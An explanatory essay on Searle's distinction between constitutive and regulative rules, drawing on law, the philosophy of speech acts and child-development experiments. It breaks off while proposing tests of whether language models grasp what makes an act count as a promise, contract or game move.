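# Whether language models grasp constitutive social rules or only regulative ones

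## What is the difference between a constitutive and a regulative rule?

Philosophers of language and law distinguish two kinds of social rule. A regulative rule governs behaviour that could exist without it. For example, people could drive without a rule telling them to keep to the left. A constitutive rule makes a kind of act, status or practice possible. People could push carved pieces around a board without the rules of chess, but nobody could give checkmate. Similarly, nobody could promise anything without a shared rule about what certain words commit a speaker to. The American philosopher John Searle gave the distinction its usual names and best-known form. It now also matters for artificial intelligence, because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, draft contracts, explain procedures and increasingly act inside companies. Researchers have begun to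 test whether these models grasp constitutive rules or only regulative ones.

### Which comes first, the rule or the activity

Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, explains the difference between regulative and constitutive rules by comparing driving with chess. Driving developed roughly as an existing activity that later needed rules to manage it, whereas there was no chess until its rules existed. To illustrate this, he imagines an absurd history in which many people were already pushing bits of wood around on boards and kept bumping into one another, so somebody laid down the rules of chess to manage the traffic.

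The two kinds of rule also tend to differ in grammar. Regulative rules are usually commands or can easily be rephrased as commands, like the rule that officers must wear ties at dinner, but many constitutive rules don't command anything. In *What is a Speech Act?*, Searle (1965) gives the example of the rule in American football that a player who carries the ball over the opponents' goal line during play scores a touchdown. This reads more like a definition than a rule, which Searle thinks is to be expected, because the rule has to define the thing it makes possible. If someone asks how a touchdown can create six points, the only answer is to state the rule. Searle thinks the old puzzle of how a promise can create an obligation has the same solution.

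A rule's grammar is an unreliable guide to its type, though. "The king moves one square at a time" looks like a restriction on how to handle a piece of wood, but Searle (2018), in *Constitutive Rules*, counts it as constitutive because it belongs to the set of rules that together make up chess, and a player who ignores enough of them is no longer playing. A constitutive system can also contain regulative rules. The United States constitution creates a government, yet its First Amendment mostly limits what that government may do. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can sort every rule reliably, but the distinction is still usable in clear cases.

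### X counts as Y in C

Searle's usual formula for a constitutive rule is "X counts as Y in context C", and rules of this form are called counts-as rules. In his 1995 book, he gives the example that a note from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C).

In the formula "X counts as Y in C", X is something that people can identify before the rule gives it any new standing, such as a piece of paper, a sound or the path of a ball. Y is the status that the rule gives to a person, thing or act, along with the rights and duties attached to it. A piece of paper is money because it has such a status, not because of its chemistry. C is the set of circumstances in which the rule works. In the lecture *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle gives the examples of a ball kicked into the net counting as a goal and certain utterances counting as making a promise.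 Both depend on the context. A child who kicks a ball into the same net at half-time does not score a goal, and an actor who says "I promise" on stage does not take on an obligation.

Greeting is another, smaller example. On Searle's account, saying "hello" on meeting someone counts as courteous recognition of that person. The same word said halfway through a conversation has a different function, perhaps to complain that the other person has stopped listening.

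Statuses matter because they carry rights, duties, permissions and authorisations, which Searle calls "deontic powers". He holds that these powers give people reasons for acting that do not depend on what they want. His example is the 2018 paper itself. He had promised to write it, so he had a reason to write it whatever his other inclinations. A greeting confers much less, perhaps only a mild claim to a greeting in return.

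Swapping one description of a thing for another normally leaves a true statement true, but swapping the Y term may not. Even if money is the root of all evil, it does not follow that bills from the Bureau count as the root of all evil under American rules. Searle takes this as a clue that institutional facts have a mental component, because people have to accept the thing *as money*.

A brute fact holds without any institution. For example, there is snow near the summit of Everest, and the sun is about 93 million miles from the earth. People need language and a unit of measurement to state that distance, but the distance itself doesn't depend on either. An institutional fact holds only because of constitutive rules. It is a brute fact that a person made a mark on paper, and an institutional fact that the mark is a signature on a contract.

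Institutional facts depend on human acceptance, but they are not matters of opinion. A tourist who decides that the note in her pocket is not a twenty-dollar bill is wrong. There are also far more institutional facts than people notice. Searle describes a man who orders a beer in a Paris café, drinks it and leaves some money. The waiter never owned the beer, the café's owner needs a licence from the French government, and the customer owes only the listed price even if he never sees the list. A physical description of the scene would include none of this. Not every institutional fact needs a rule laid down in advance. A group may start treating one of its members as leader without such a rule, and Searle suspects that some institutions begin this way.

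### Where the distinction came from

The idea is older than Searle. Lorini and Żełaniec (2018), in *The Background of Constitutive Rules*, trace it to a lecture that the Polish legal scholar Czesław Znamierowski gave in Lwów in 1923, in which he distinguished "construction norms" from norms that command. A year later he wrote that a construction norm creates possibilities of action that could not exist without it. He too used chess as an example, along with the bids and tricks of contract bridge. He wrote in Polish, and Searle's 1964 paper does not mention him.

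Searle credited John Rawls with the first published version of the distinction. Rawls's *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) separates justifying a practice from justifying a particular action that falls under it. In baseball, for example, asking whether batters should get three strikes is different from asking whether this batter is out. Lorini and Żełaniec trace Searle's notion of an institutional fact to Elizabeth Anscombe's essay "On Brute Facts" (1958). An online biographical article, *John Rogers Searle* (2018), also lists G.C.J. Midgley as a source for the two kinds of rule. The philosopher Max Black suggested the words "X counts as Y".

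Later writers asked what constitutive rules depend on. Lorini and Żełaniec retell Hubert Schwyzer's 1969 thought experiment. In an imaginary country, a priest enacts a game of chess once a year to learn the will of the gods. If white mates black, the crops will flourish. The priest follows every rule of chess, but nobody wins or loses, because the people have no concept of a game or of victory. So a complete list of the rules of chess may still leave out something that players understand. The rules presuppose the concept of winning, which comes from elsewhere.

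### What it takes to promise

Promising is Searle's most careful example, and it belongs to a large family. A speech act is an act done by saying something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Speech Acts* offers a rough test: a person can perform one by saying that he or she is doing so. "I resign" can be a resignation, whereas "I convince you" convinces nobody. A felicity condition is a condition that must hold for a speech act to come off properly. In 1965 Searle gave nine for a sincere promise, which come to this in plain words:

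1. Speaker and hearer can communicate in earnest. They share a language, know what they are doing, and are not joking, acting or under threat.
2. The speaker's words express some definite content.
3. That content is a future act of the speaker's own. Nobody can promise to have done something, or promise that somebody else will do it.
4. The hearer would rather have the act done than not, and the speaker believes so.
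5. It is not already obvious to both of them that the speaker will do it anyway.
6. The speaker intends to do it.
7. The speaker intends the words to create an obligation to do it.
8. The speaker wants the hearer to recognise both intentions, and to do so through the conventional meaning of the words.
9. The words are ones that, by the rules of the language, people use for making promises.

Searle draws five rules for using a phrase such as "I promise" from conditions 2 to 7. Four are restrictions. A speaker may use the phrase only about their own future act, only if the hearer wants the act, only if it is not obvious that the speaker would do it anyway, and only if the speaker intends to do it. The fifth rule is instead that uttering the phrase counts as undertaking an obligation. A person who had learned only the four restrictions would know when to avoid saying "I promise" but would not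 know what saying it does.

Searle (1969), in *The structure of illocutionary acts*, a chapter of his book *Speech Acts*, states that some defects in a speech act do not prevent it from being performed. A speaker who has no intention of keeping a promise, for example, has still promised. Searle amends condition 6 to allow for this, requiring only that the speaker take responsibility for having the intention, which is why "I promise to come but I do not intend to" sounds absurd. Condition 7 is stricter, because a speaker who does not intend the words to bind him has not promised. Searle argues that this is why Dickens's Mr Pickwick did not promise to marry his landlady. Condition 4 separates promises from threats. When a teacher tells a lazy student "I promise you I will fail you", Searle is inclined to call it a warning phrased as a promise. He also admits that ordinary promising has no sharp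 boundaries, and he analyses only the central cases.

A greeting requires much less. It has no propositional content and no sincerity condition, so a man who grudgingly says "hello" to his neighbour has still greeted him.

Searle's earlier and more controversial paper, *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), examines what follows from a promise. It starts from the bare fact that Jones uttered the words "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars". Under the right conditions, uttering those words is promising, and to promise is to place oneself under an obligation. If Jones has placed himself under an obligation then, other things being equal, he is under one, and so, other things being equal, he ought to pay. The constitutive rule applies at the first step, where uttering the words counts as making a promise. The qualification "other things being equal" allows for whatever may cancel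 or outweigh the debt.

An obvious objection is that the argument tacitly assumes a moral principle, that people ought to keep their promises. Searle replies that the objection confuses two questions. One is whether people should have the institution of promising at all, which can be asked from outside it. The other is whether one ought to keep a promise, which, asked from inside the institution, is like asking whether triangles have three sides. Philosophers still disagree about whether this succeeds in deriving values from facts. Butchard and D'Amico (2018), in *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics*, defend a version of the derivation, arguing that Searle supplies a theory of institutions in which people collectively accept certain actions as placing someone under an obligation. Even a reader who rejects the conclusion can use the derivation to distinguish the words spoken,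 the act of promising, and the resulting obligation.

### Fines and void wills

A court fines a driver who speeds, but if a woman signs her will without witnesses, she is not fined and the will is invalid. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart built an argument on this contrast in *The Variety of Laws*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Section 9 of the Wills Act 1837 requires two witnesses. Anyone who ignores it has broken no duty and committed no offence, but the result is a nullity, an attempted act that does not count at all. A sanction, by contrast, is a penalty or rebuff that follows a breach of a rule.

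Hart wrote only about law, and he distinguished "power-conferring" rules from rules that impose duties. But his power-conferring rules for wills, contracts and marriages fit Searle's formula well. For example, a document with the right signatures counts as a will.

Some jurists tried to reduce the two kinds of law to one by treating nullity as a mild punishment. On their view, the risk that a will may be void pushes people to find witnesses, much as the risk of prison keeps them from theft. Hart replies that nullity often hurts nobody. A defendant who learns that a contract never bound him because he was under age may be delighted. He adds that the rules on the form of contracts withhold legal recognition from informal promises between friends but aren't meant to eliminate them. To think otherwise, Hart writes, would be like supposing that the scoring rules of a game exist to eliminate every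 move except scoring.

His best argument is that a criminal law without its punishment still sets an intelligible standard, such as not assaulting people, whereas the rule that a will needs witnesses does not survive without nullity. If a will without witnesses were just as valid as one with them, witnesses would not be required. Likewise, a rule under which a ball that misses the posts still scores is not a scoring rule.

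Someone who breaks a regulative rule still performs the act, but wrongly, as when a driver goes too fast, whereas someone who fails to meet a constitutive rule doesn't perform the intended act at all, and usually hasn't done anything wrong. Breaking a promise is a failure of the first kind, because a person can only break a promise they have made.

Hart describes how real institutions make the distinction less clear. If a judge makes an order outside the court's jurisdiction, the order stands until a higher court quashes it, because public order would suffer if everyone could decide for themselves which rulings were void. The law can also add a penalty where a constitutive condition fails, for example by making it an offence for an unqualified person to take part in legislative proceedings. A penalty therefore does not prove that a rule is merely regulative. Hart's subtraction, which means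 considering whether the act would count without the penalty, is a better guide.

### From a pen stroke to an office door

In the 2018 paper, Searle points out that counts-as rules can stack, with the Y of one rule serving as the X of the next. For example, uttering a sentence counts as promising, some promises count as taking on a legal obligation, and taking on certain obligations counts as getting married. Similarly, when someone takes an ordinary job, moving a pen across the last page of the offer counts as signing it, and signing it counts as accepting the job.

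| Link | The rule | Kind | If its condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink to signature | Her own mark in the space provided counts as her signature | Constitutive | The page carries a scribble |
| Signature to contract | An adult's signature on the firm's offer counts as making a contract | Constitutive | There is no contract |
| Contract to employee | A person who has contracted to work for the firm counts as its employee | Constitutive | She is still an outsider |
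| Employee to office | Employees may enter the office, and others must stay out | Regulative | Someone who walks in anyway has entered, and a guard may remove them |

The last link is regulative by Searle's test because it governs walking through a door, which is possible without the rule or any institution. A burglar can do it. The rule does add to what an employee of this firm may do, and permission to enter is arguably one of the rights that make up the status of employee, which would make the rule partly constitutive too.

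The order of the links matters for working out what has gone wrong. Suppose the signer is fifteen and the law lets only adults make such a contract. She has broken no rule by signing, but there is no contract, so she is not an employee and has no permission to enter. Suppose instead that a properly hired employee comes in at midnight, against a rule on opening hours. Her manager may reprimand her, but she still has her contract and her job. A person who knew only the rule on the door could not tell these cases apart, because in both someone appears to be in the building who should not be.

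### The question about language models

A language model is a program trained on text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. A chatbot's output is text for a person to read. An agent is a model connected to tools, so its output can also send an email, change a record or place an order, often over many steps without a person approving each one. A chatbot that misunderstands contracts gives bad advice, but an agent with the same misunderstanding may send an acceptance that binds the firm or report a deal that does not exist.

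Searle wrote in 2018 that his dog Tarski could learn to come when called but could not learn activities that depend on constitutive rules, such as playing chess or voting, because these exist only where someone can represent them in something like human language. He conceded that this was arguable. Even if he was right, it does not settle whether language models, which produce human language fluently, grasp constitutive rules. He made language a requirement for having such rules but did not argue that fluency alone is enough to grasp them.

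A model could learn every "do" and "don't" of a practice. It could correctly advise people to keep their promises, tell footballers not to handle the ball and warn visitors not to enter without a badge. It might still not know what makes an utterance a promise or a signature a contract, or notice that no promise or contract has been made when a required condition is missing. The question is whether language models know what makes something count as a particular act, or only what people may and may not do.

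## Can the two kinds of rule be told apart reliably?

Asking whether a model knows what makes something count as a promise, or only the dos and don'ts of promising, assumes that the two are different. Several philosophers doubt that they are. Some think a constitutive rule can be restated as regulative rules plus a name, and others think every rule is constitutive in some way. If they are right, a model that had learned only regulative rules might lack only some vocabulary.

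### Property without the word "property"

*Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) gives the most detailed version of the rewording objection, using a simplified form of property. Two people want the same piece of land. If both use it, they fight and each gets 0. If only one uses it, that person gets 2. Anyone who stays away gets 1. They can avoid fights if both follow one instruction: use the land if you got there first, and otherwise leave it alone. If each arrives first half the time, each averages 1.5, and neither can do better by ignoring the instruction while the other follows it.

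Hindriks and Guala sum up this practice in a single rule, which they class as regulative: whoever first occupies a piece of land has the right to its exclusive use. This rule does not contain the word "property", which they then introduce by splitting it into two rules.

- **Base rule:** if a person is the first to occupy a piece of land, it is her property.
- **Status rule:** if a piece of land is a person's property, she has the right to use it.

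Together these make up a constitutive rule, with first occupation as the X term and property as the Y term. Deleting the word "property" and rejoining the halves gives back the original rule, and people would behave the same way under either version. Money works similarly. In medieval Finland squirrel pelts were money (the base rule), and money is a medium of exchange (the status rule). Without the word "money", the two rules reduce to one statement, that Finns used squirrel pelts as a medium of exchange. Hindriks and Guala conclude that constitutive rules are systems of regulative rules with names added.

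The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross had made much the same argument in the 1950s. *In defence of constitutive rules* (Roversi, 2021) recounts his example of an imaginary tribe who believe that anyone who eats the chief's food becomes "tû-tû", and that anyone who is tû-tû must undergo a purification ceremony. Ross argued that the word means nothing, because the tribe could simply require purification of anyone who eats the chief's food. He thought "ownership" works the same way, although he admitted that a legal code without the word would be too unwieldy to use.

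Suppose a legal system has five ways of acquiring a thing and six consequences of owning it. With the word "owner", lawmakers need eleven rules, five for how someone becomes an owner and six for what follows. Without it they need thirty, one for each pairing. If they later add another way of acquiring things, they need one new rule with the word and six without it. The two codes give the same verdicts, but someone who understood ownership would know all six consequences of the new kind of acquisition, while someone who had memorised thirty separate rules would not know any of them.

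### What the rewording leaves out

Searle rejected the reduction. The instruction in the land game tells each person when to use the land and when to leave it alone, but it does not mention rights, and a real owner does not have to use her land at all. The right appears only when Hindriks and Guala summarise the instruction as a rule, so on Searle's view they have assumed the right they needed to derive.

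One of Hindriks and Guala's own examples supports Searle. Male speckled wood butterflies compete for patches of sunlight on the woodland floor, and the male that arrived first nearly always keeps the patch. The butterflies follow the same pattern as the two people with the land, but they have no property. Hindriks and Guala explain the difference by saying that people also represent the pattern in symbols and can replace it with another. Searle answers that not just any representation is enough. A landowner who loses her field to an intruder has grounds for complaint, which a butterfly that loses its patch does not.

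This seems right as an objection to the bare instruction, but it does not apply to the rewording itself. The word "property" can be removed, as in "Whoever first occupies the land has the right to its exclusive use", but the right cannot. *Can There Be Institutions Without Constitutive Rules?* similarly argues that regulative rules can be enough for an institution, and that the distinctive feature of institutions is their deontic powers, the rights and duties that Searle also treats as central. Hindriks, in *Constitutive Rules, Language, and Ontology*, likewise accepts that the distinction is linguistic but argues that constitutive rules make an underlying reality apparent.

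Roversi thinks the rewording loses something more. He describes a student who fails an exam and asks his professor for help, which would take a week or two of personal teaching. The professor replies that he has already done his duty, and the student retorts, "But you are a professor!" No university rule requires the extra teaching. If "professor" were only shorthand for a list of rules, the retort would make no sense, yet the professor worries about it for the rest of the day. Roversi concludes that the status has a purpose, which people can appeal to when they argue about what its rules should be.

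A sceptic could say that Colasanti is making an ordinary moral appeal. Roversi answers that the professor is worried about having been unprofessional, which is different from having been unkind. The sceptic could also say that the purpose belongs to the regulative rules themselves, but Roversi replies that individual rules don't have enough of a purpose. The rule that bishops move diagonally limits a piece in an interesting way, but so does every other rule of movement in chess. Players can see the point of this rule only if they think of the bishop as a piece with its own role among the others. Similarly, lawmakers who first had to regulate intellectual property could adapt the existing idea of ownership instead of starting from nothing.

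These replies show that status words contribute to reasoning. They don't quite show that the words depend on a separate kind of rule, since a set of regulative rules could have a purpose that none of its members has alone. Roversi (2019) holds that being constitutive is a way of using rules, not a kind of rule. For example, "Well-mannered people do not step onto flowerbeds" works as a prohibition in a park with a sign about flowerbeds, but in a handbook of etiquette it can help define good manners.

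### Grounding in place of rules

In *The Ant Trap* (2015), the philosopher Brian Epstein remarks that constitutive rules are neither constitutive nor rules. He wants to replace them with grounding, a notion from metaphysics. One fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first without being its effect. Roversi gives the example of a father who promises his son a video game. The boy's good marks are part of the cause of the promise, but the father's uttering certain words grounds it. Epstein adds a relation he calls anchoring, for whatever makes such words ground a promise at all, such as a community's acceptance.

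Roversi defends constitutive rules against this account. Grounding can explain what makes somebody a professor, namely an appointment and the right examinations. But Colasanti is making a claim about what a professor ought to do, and does not dispute how somebody becomes one. In Hindriks and Guala's terms, grounding covers the base rule and leaves out the status rule. Defenders of grounding could build duties into the grounding relation, but Roversi thinks they would then have constitutive rules under another name.

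### Paying tax and keeping promises

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz attacked the distinction by arguing that regulative rules create acts too. *Constitutive and Regulative Rules* (Placani, 2017) sets out his example. A man can hand £50 to Mr Jones, a tax inspector, whether or not there is a tax law, but he can't pay income tax unless there is one. In the same way, he can say "I promise" without any rule about promising, but he can't promise. If a rule is constitutive because it allows an act to be described in a new way, then the rule that people must pay tax is as constitutive as the rule for making promises. Raz concluded that all rules are both constitutive and regulative.

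Morin, in *Three ways of misunderstanding the power of rules*, agrees and recommends dropping the distinction. Without a smoking ban, Doris could still refrain from smoking in the pub, but she could not obey the ban. Morin considers this true but trivial, like the fact that nobody can eat an apple unless there are apples. He also shows that the "counts as" wording is weak evidence that a rule is constitutive. The rule that driving on the left in the United States counts as an infraction has the form of a constitutive rule, and one can easily rephrase the chess rule for the knight as an instruction about where to move it.

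Placani replies that Raz has shown only that the new descriptions are a bad test. She proposes to distinguish the two kinds of rule by whether the rule itself gives people a reason to do something. A speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour gives drivers a reason to stay below 90. The rule for castling, the chess move in which the king and a rook move together, settles only how to castle and gives nobody a reason to do it. The tax law gives people a reason to pay, but the rule that "I promise" makes a promise gives nobody a reason to promise.

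Placani's test handles Raz's example well, but it requires her to class "promises ought to be kept" as regulative, because that rule gives people a reason to act. The rule for making a promise is then constitutive, and the duty to keep the promise comes from elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with Searle's view that to promise *is* to take on an obligation. On her classification, somebody could also know all the constitutive rules of promising without knowing that a promise binds anyone.

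Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, makes the milder point that when the law lays down an official way of doing something, other ways become less available or less acceptable, even if nobody has forbidden them. He calls this the regulative overhang of constitutive rules. For example, once a valid will needs two witnesses, people have much less use for a spoken wish at the bedside. Placani's test still separates such a rule from a command, because discouraging an alternative is different from demanding that people avoid it. Searle himself wrote in 1964 that constitutive rules also regulate. This overlap matters to anyone who studies behaviour, because a person who always finds two witnesses may understand what makes a will valid, or may simply have learned that people are supposed to find two.

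Morin also tries to explain why people feel so strongly that some rules define a practice. In a small experiment, he told participants about Olga, who teaches her son Alix a recipe that uses stale bread, milk and mustard. Alix uses ketchup instead of mustard. Participants rated from 0 to 9 whether he had truly made Olga's recipe. When the recipe had no name, the average rating was 2.75 if Olga had just invented it and 2.92 if it was typical of her country. When Olga called it "the Barratz", the averages were 2.34 and 1.63, respectively. The effect is small, but it suggests that a name alone makes people stricter about what belongs to a practice. Part of the apparent difference between the two kinds of rule may therefore come from naming.

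### Illegal moves and unplayed games

Placani holds that nobody can violate a constitutive rule. On this view, a player who tries to castle with the wrong pieces fails to castle, rather than castling badly. García-Carpintero, in *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds*, thinks this is wrong about real games. Gaylord Perry threw illegal pitches throughout his career and is in the baseball Hall of Fame, and nobody concludes that his team never played baseball. Even in chess, under the American tournament rules that García-Carpintero cites, an illegal move stands if the players discover it more than ten moves later, so a player can castle out of check, which is forbidden, and still have castled.

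García-Carpintero therefore holds that constitutive rules contain a "must" and don't merely list the conditions under which an act takes place. Part of the definition of castling, for example, is that a player must not do it while in check. Because the rule is a prohibition, people who break it by cheating or by mistake can still be playing chess. The philosopher Bernard Suits imagines a spoilsport who answers checkmate by lifting his king and waving it about in the air. García-Carpintero thinks, however, that such a player can't rationally intend to be answerable to the rules, and so is no longer playing chess.

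If this is right, Hart's contrast between breach and nullity does not match the two kinds of rule exactly. Failing to meet a constitutive rule sometimes makes the act a nullity and sometimes only makes it improper. The result depends on how the practice treats the failure, so nobody can infer it from the rule's grammar.

García-Carpintero takes a further distinction from Rawls, between the blueprint of a practice and a practice that is in force. Anyone can write the rules of a new kind of chess in which pawns move backwards. The rules define a possible game, but they give nobody a reason to do anything until some people take it up. Similarly, in Morin's example, he could decide that the top left key of his keyboard is called Jacqueline, which would be a well-formed constitutive rule with no social effect. García-Carpintero holds that a blueprint comes into force when people collectively accept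 it, through a convention, an agreement or social norms more generally.

Regulative rules, like constitutive ones, have to be in force, so this requirement can't be used to tell the two kinds apart. According to *Regulative Rules* (2024), a rule of etiquette or traffic is in force because an authority has enacted it or a community has accepted it. But knowing what a rule says is different from knowing whether it is in force. Someone may be able to recite the rule about squirrel pelts, but to go shopping in Helsinki they also need to know that it is no longer in force.

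### Sorting the sentences of a law

Public policy researchers have to tell the two kinds of rule apart in practice. Many use the Institutional Grammar, a method that Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom devised for breaking laws and policies into their parts. *IG Parser* (2025), which describes software for the Institutional Grammar, notes that the method also applies to informal rules, including ones that researchers have only observed in behaviour. In the current version of the method, coders label each statement as regulative or constitutive, and *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2022) gives four main tests for doing so.

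| Test | Constitutive | Regulative |
|---|---|---|
| What is the statement for? | It defines, introduces or changes an actor, role, action or object | It compels, restrains or permits somebody's action |
| What follows from a violation? | The system changes, for example because something fails to come about | Any other consequence |
| What does "must" or "may" express? | What is necessary or possible for the thing defined | A duty or a choice for the person responsible |
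| Does somebody receive a right, role or power? | Yes | The test does not apply |

The test about violations is close to Hart's contrast between nullity and sanction. The tests work well on plain cases. *Automating the Analysis of Institutional Design in International Agreements* (Wróblewska, Pieliński and colleagues, 2023) takes its examples from a UNESCO convention on cultural heritage. The statement that "international cooperation" includes the exchange of experience is constitutive because it defines a term, while the statement that each member state may ask for financial assistance once a year is regulative because it permits an action. Even here the tests can conflict. Permission to ask a committee for money looks rather like a right, and by the fourth test a statement that gives somebody a right is constitutive.

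Frantz and Siddiki call statements that mix the two kinds of rule "hybrids." For example, an American farming regulation requires producers to maintain preventive health care for livestock and then lists what such care includes. The duty is regulative and the list is constitutive. Coders can usually split a hybrid into separate statements.

Other statements fit both labels as a whole, and coders may label these twice. For example, a statement that members of a certain Council have the right to take any other public post is constitutive as written, because it gives members a right. But a right for one person normally implies a duty for someone else, so a coder can also rewrite it as a regulative rule that nobody may disqualify a Council member from holding another office. The rewording objection applies here, but the coder has to add an actor, since the original sentence doesn't mention anyone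 who might do the disqualifying. Frantz and Siddiki warn that such changes may alter the meaning and that critics could challenge them.

Another of their examples comes from a set of rules for organic farms, which ends with a statement that its paragraphs do not apply to traces of genetically modified material. A coder who looks only at this sentence will call it constitutive, because it changes what the other rules cover, but one who follows its links to those rules can restate it as an instruction that farms may not apply the paragraphs to such traces. This restatement is regulative, but it changes the rule's meaning by turning an exemption for farmers into a prohibition on them.

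Frantz and Siddiki recommend that each research team decide beforehand how far coders should follow such links, and run small tests of whether coders agree. This should make the labels more consistent. But two teams studying different things could still label the same sentence differently, even if each team is consistent. Agreement within a team would show that its coders had learned a shared convention, not that the sentence has only one correct label.

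Wróblewska and colleagues trained a simple program to sort statements by kind, using 249 labelled statements and 70 telltale words and short phrases. Tested on 84 other statements, it scored 92% on F1, a measure that combines how many statements of a kind a program finds with how often its labels are right. This score measures the program's agreement with the labels it was given, not agreement between two human coders. A program can sort most of these statements by counting phrases, without any understanding of committees or conventions, so labelling rules correctly does not show that a language model grasps them.

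### What a test of a model can look for

If constitutive rules can always be reworded as regulative ones, a model could learn about property entirely as dos and don'ts, with every right restated as a duty on somebody else and every exception included. It would give the same verdicts on familiar cases as a model that had learned what property is. Saying that it grasped "only regulative rules" might then describe the wording of what it had learned rather than a stable feature of the model.

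A difference could still appear when the rules change. Suppose a community has always treated the first occupier of a piece of land as its owner, and owners may fence the land, sell it and turn visitors away. The community now decides that the owner is whoever registers the land. Someone who understands ownership as a status will infer that the person on the register has all three rights and that an unregistered occupier has lost them, although nobody has restated the rules on fences, sales or visitors. Researchers can check whether a model draws these inferences, and whether it still does so when an invented word replaces "owner". They can do this without first settling whether the registration rule is constitutive or a regulative rule with a name.

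## What would show that a model grasps a constitutive rule?

Developmental psychologists have faced a similar problem with children, who follow rules before they can explain them. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught two- and three-year-olds invented games and then had a puppet play them wrongly. They based the experiments on Searle's account of constitutive rules, so their design is a useful starting point for testing a language model.

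### A puppet that plays the game wrongly

One of the games used a building block and a polystyrene board with a gutter at one end. An adult showed the child two ways of getting the block into the gutter: pushing it with a wooden bat, or lifting the board so that it slid. In the game condition, the adult called pushing "daxing" and treated lifting as a mistake. In the control condition, the adult presented the two actions as equally good and named neither. A puppet called Max then arrived, said either "I'm gonna dax now!" or "I'm gonna show you something!", and lifted the board in both cases.

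The researchers counted replies such as "It does not go like this!" as normative protest and "Not in this hole!" as imperative protest, since a child might give such an order out of personal preference. The 24 three-year-olds made more normative protests when Max had said he was daxing. The 24 two-year-olds showed a difference only when the researchers included imperative protests.

In a second study, the researchers kept the rule and the act the same and changed only the context. Another 24 three-year-olds first built things with blocks, then learned a version of daxing. In this version, one block served as a die, and its colour decided whether a player could put a block through a hole in a wall. Max then said either that he was going to dax too or that he would rather build, and in both cases he built with the blocks. The children protested much more when he had said he was going to dax.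 In Searle's terms, they noticed whether Max was in context C. The difference was weaker among a further 24 two-year-olds, who learned a simpler version of the game and hardly used normative language.

The 2008 paper gives average scores but not how many children protested. In *Young children's protest*, Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) put the three-year-olds' normative protest at between 0.8 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 2, or about one task in two. When they acted out daxing with miniature puppets for 32 children aged three to five, 15 protested normatively and 12 did not protest at all. The silent children may still have noticed the mistake. Rakoczy and his colleagues found that children who were more willing to correct Max during a warm-up also protested more in the games, so shyness probably explains some of the silence.

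### Mistaken or forbidden

Brinck (2015), in *Understanding social norms and constitutive rules*, argues that these experiments confuse constitutive rules with social norms. A constitutive rule defines what counts as daxing, whereas a social norm prescribes what people ought to do. Brinck illustrates the difference with two schoolteachers. One got the job with a forged diploma, and once the forgery is discovered he no longer counts as a teacher. The other is properly qualified but arrives late and plays computer games all day. He breaks the norms for teachers but is still a teacher. Brinck borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's terms "misfire", for an attempted act that fails to take effect, and "abuse", for an act that takes effect but is done improperly.

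On this view Max misfires when he lifts the board, because he is not daxing. Brinck compares him to a footballer who announces that he will score, then sits down behind the ball. Another footballer kicks the ball into the net while pushing the goalkeeper to the ground. A team-mate could shout "It's wrong!" at either of them, but would mean "mistaken" to the first and "forbidden" to the second. Brinck thinks the children meant "mistaken", because in the videos they first offer to show Max how to dax, and get angry only when he keeps ignoring them. Brinck would therefore call their protests "informative" rather than "normative". Brinck proposes a new experiment in which Max does dax, by pushing the block with the bat, but breaks the norms of playing together by doing it violently or hidden behind a curtain.

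If Brinck is right, the experiments are weak evidence about how children come to understand social norms but better evidence about constitutive rules, since Brinck accepts that three-year-olds grasp what counts as daxing. The criticism relies on the view that nobody can violate a constitutive rule, which García-Carpintero rejects. *Young Children Enforce Social Norms* (2012) likewise treats games as clear cases of "constitutive norms" that players can break. On that view, a child could be informing Max and rebuking him at once. But "wrong" can still mean either that an act doesn't count as daxing or that Max shouldn't have done it, so a test of a language model has to check more than whether the model calls an act wrong.

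Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello argue against the idea that children who correct a puppet are only trying to help it. In *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation* (2012), three-year-olds watched either Max, a puppet from their own group, or Henri, an outsider puppet with a French accent. When the puppet used an object ineffectively, for example by pressing on a music box instead of turning its crank, the children corrected Max and Henri equally often. When it played a game differently from the adult, 13 of 16 children protested against Max but only 6 of 16 against Henri. If the children only wanted to help, they should have helped Henri with the game too. Brinck replies that they were playing with Max, so it mattered more to them that he understood the game, and the results fit this explanation as well.

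Brandl and colleagues suggest that the children may instead have protested because they were siding with the adult who taught them the game, or because what Max did didn't match what he said. To test the second idea, the researchers showed 37 children a toy figure who announced that she was going to cross the road. Only 5 children said anything when she crossed at a red light, but 15 did when she crossed the yard instead, which broke no rule. Mismatch can't be the whole explanation, though, because the puppets in the study with Max and Henri never announced that they were going to play the game.

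*Rethinking Norm Psychology* offers a simpler explanation, that children dislike unexpected events and have learned that words like "No!" and "must" make other people change what they are doing. This would be an even greater concern with a language model, which has learned from vast amounts of text what people say after a mistake. It could write "That's not how you dax!" without working out whether anybody had daxed.

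### Six tests for a model

A model that grasps a constitutive rule should first be able to name what an act counts as when the description omits that name. If it reads that Max pushed the block into the gutter with the bat, it should say that he daxed. Naming is the easiest of the six tests and proves little on its own, because some definitions only attach a label. Brandl and colleagues recall Searle's example that an object designed for one person to sit on counts as a chair. Anything that fits the description is already a chair, so calling it one gives it no new status.

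The model should also notice when the same act stops counting because the context has changed. The daxing study with the building blocks already provides such a test. Some items should change the context without an announcement, for instance by having the game end before Max picks up the blocks. Otherwise a model could pass by reacting to the words "not gonna dax".

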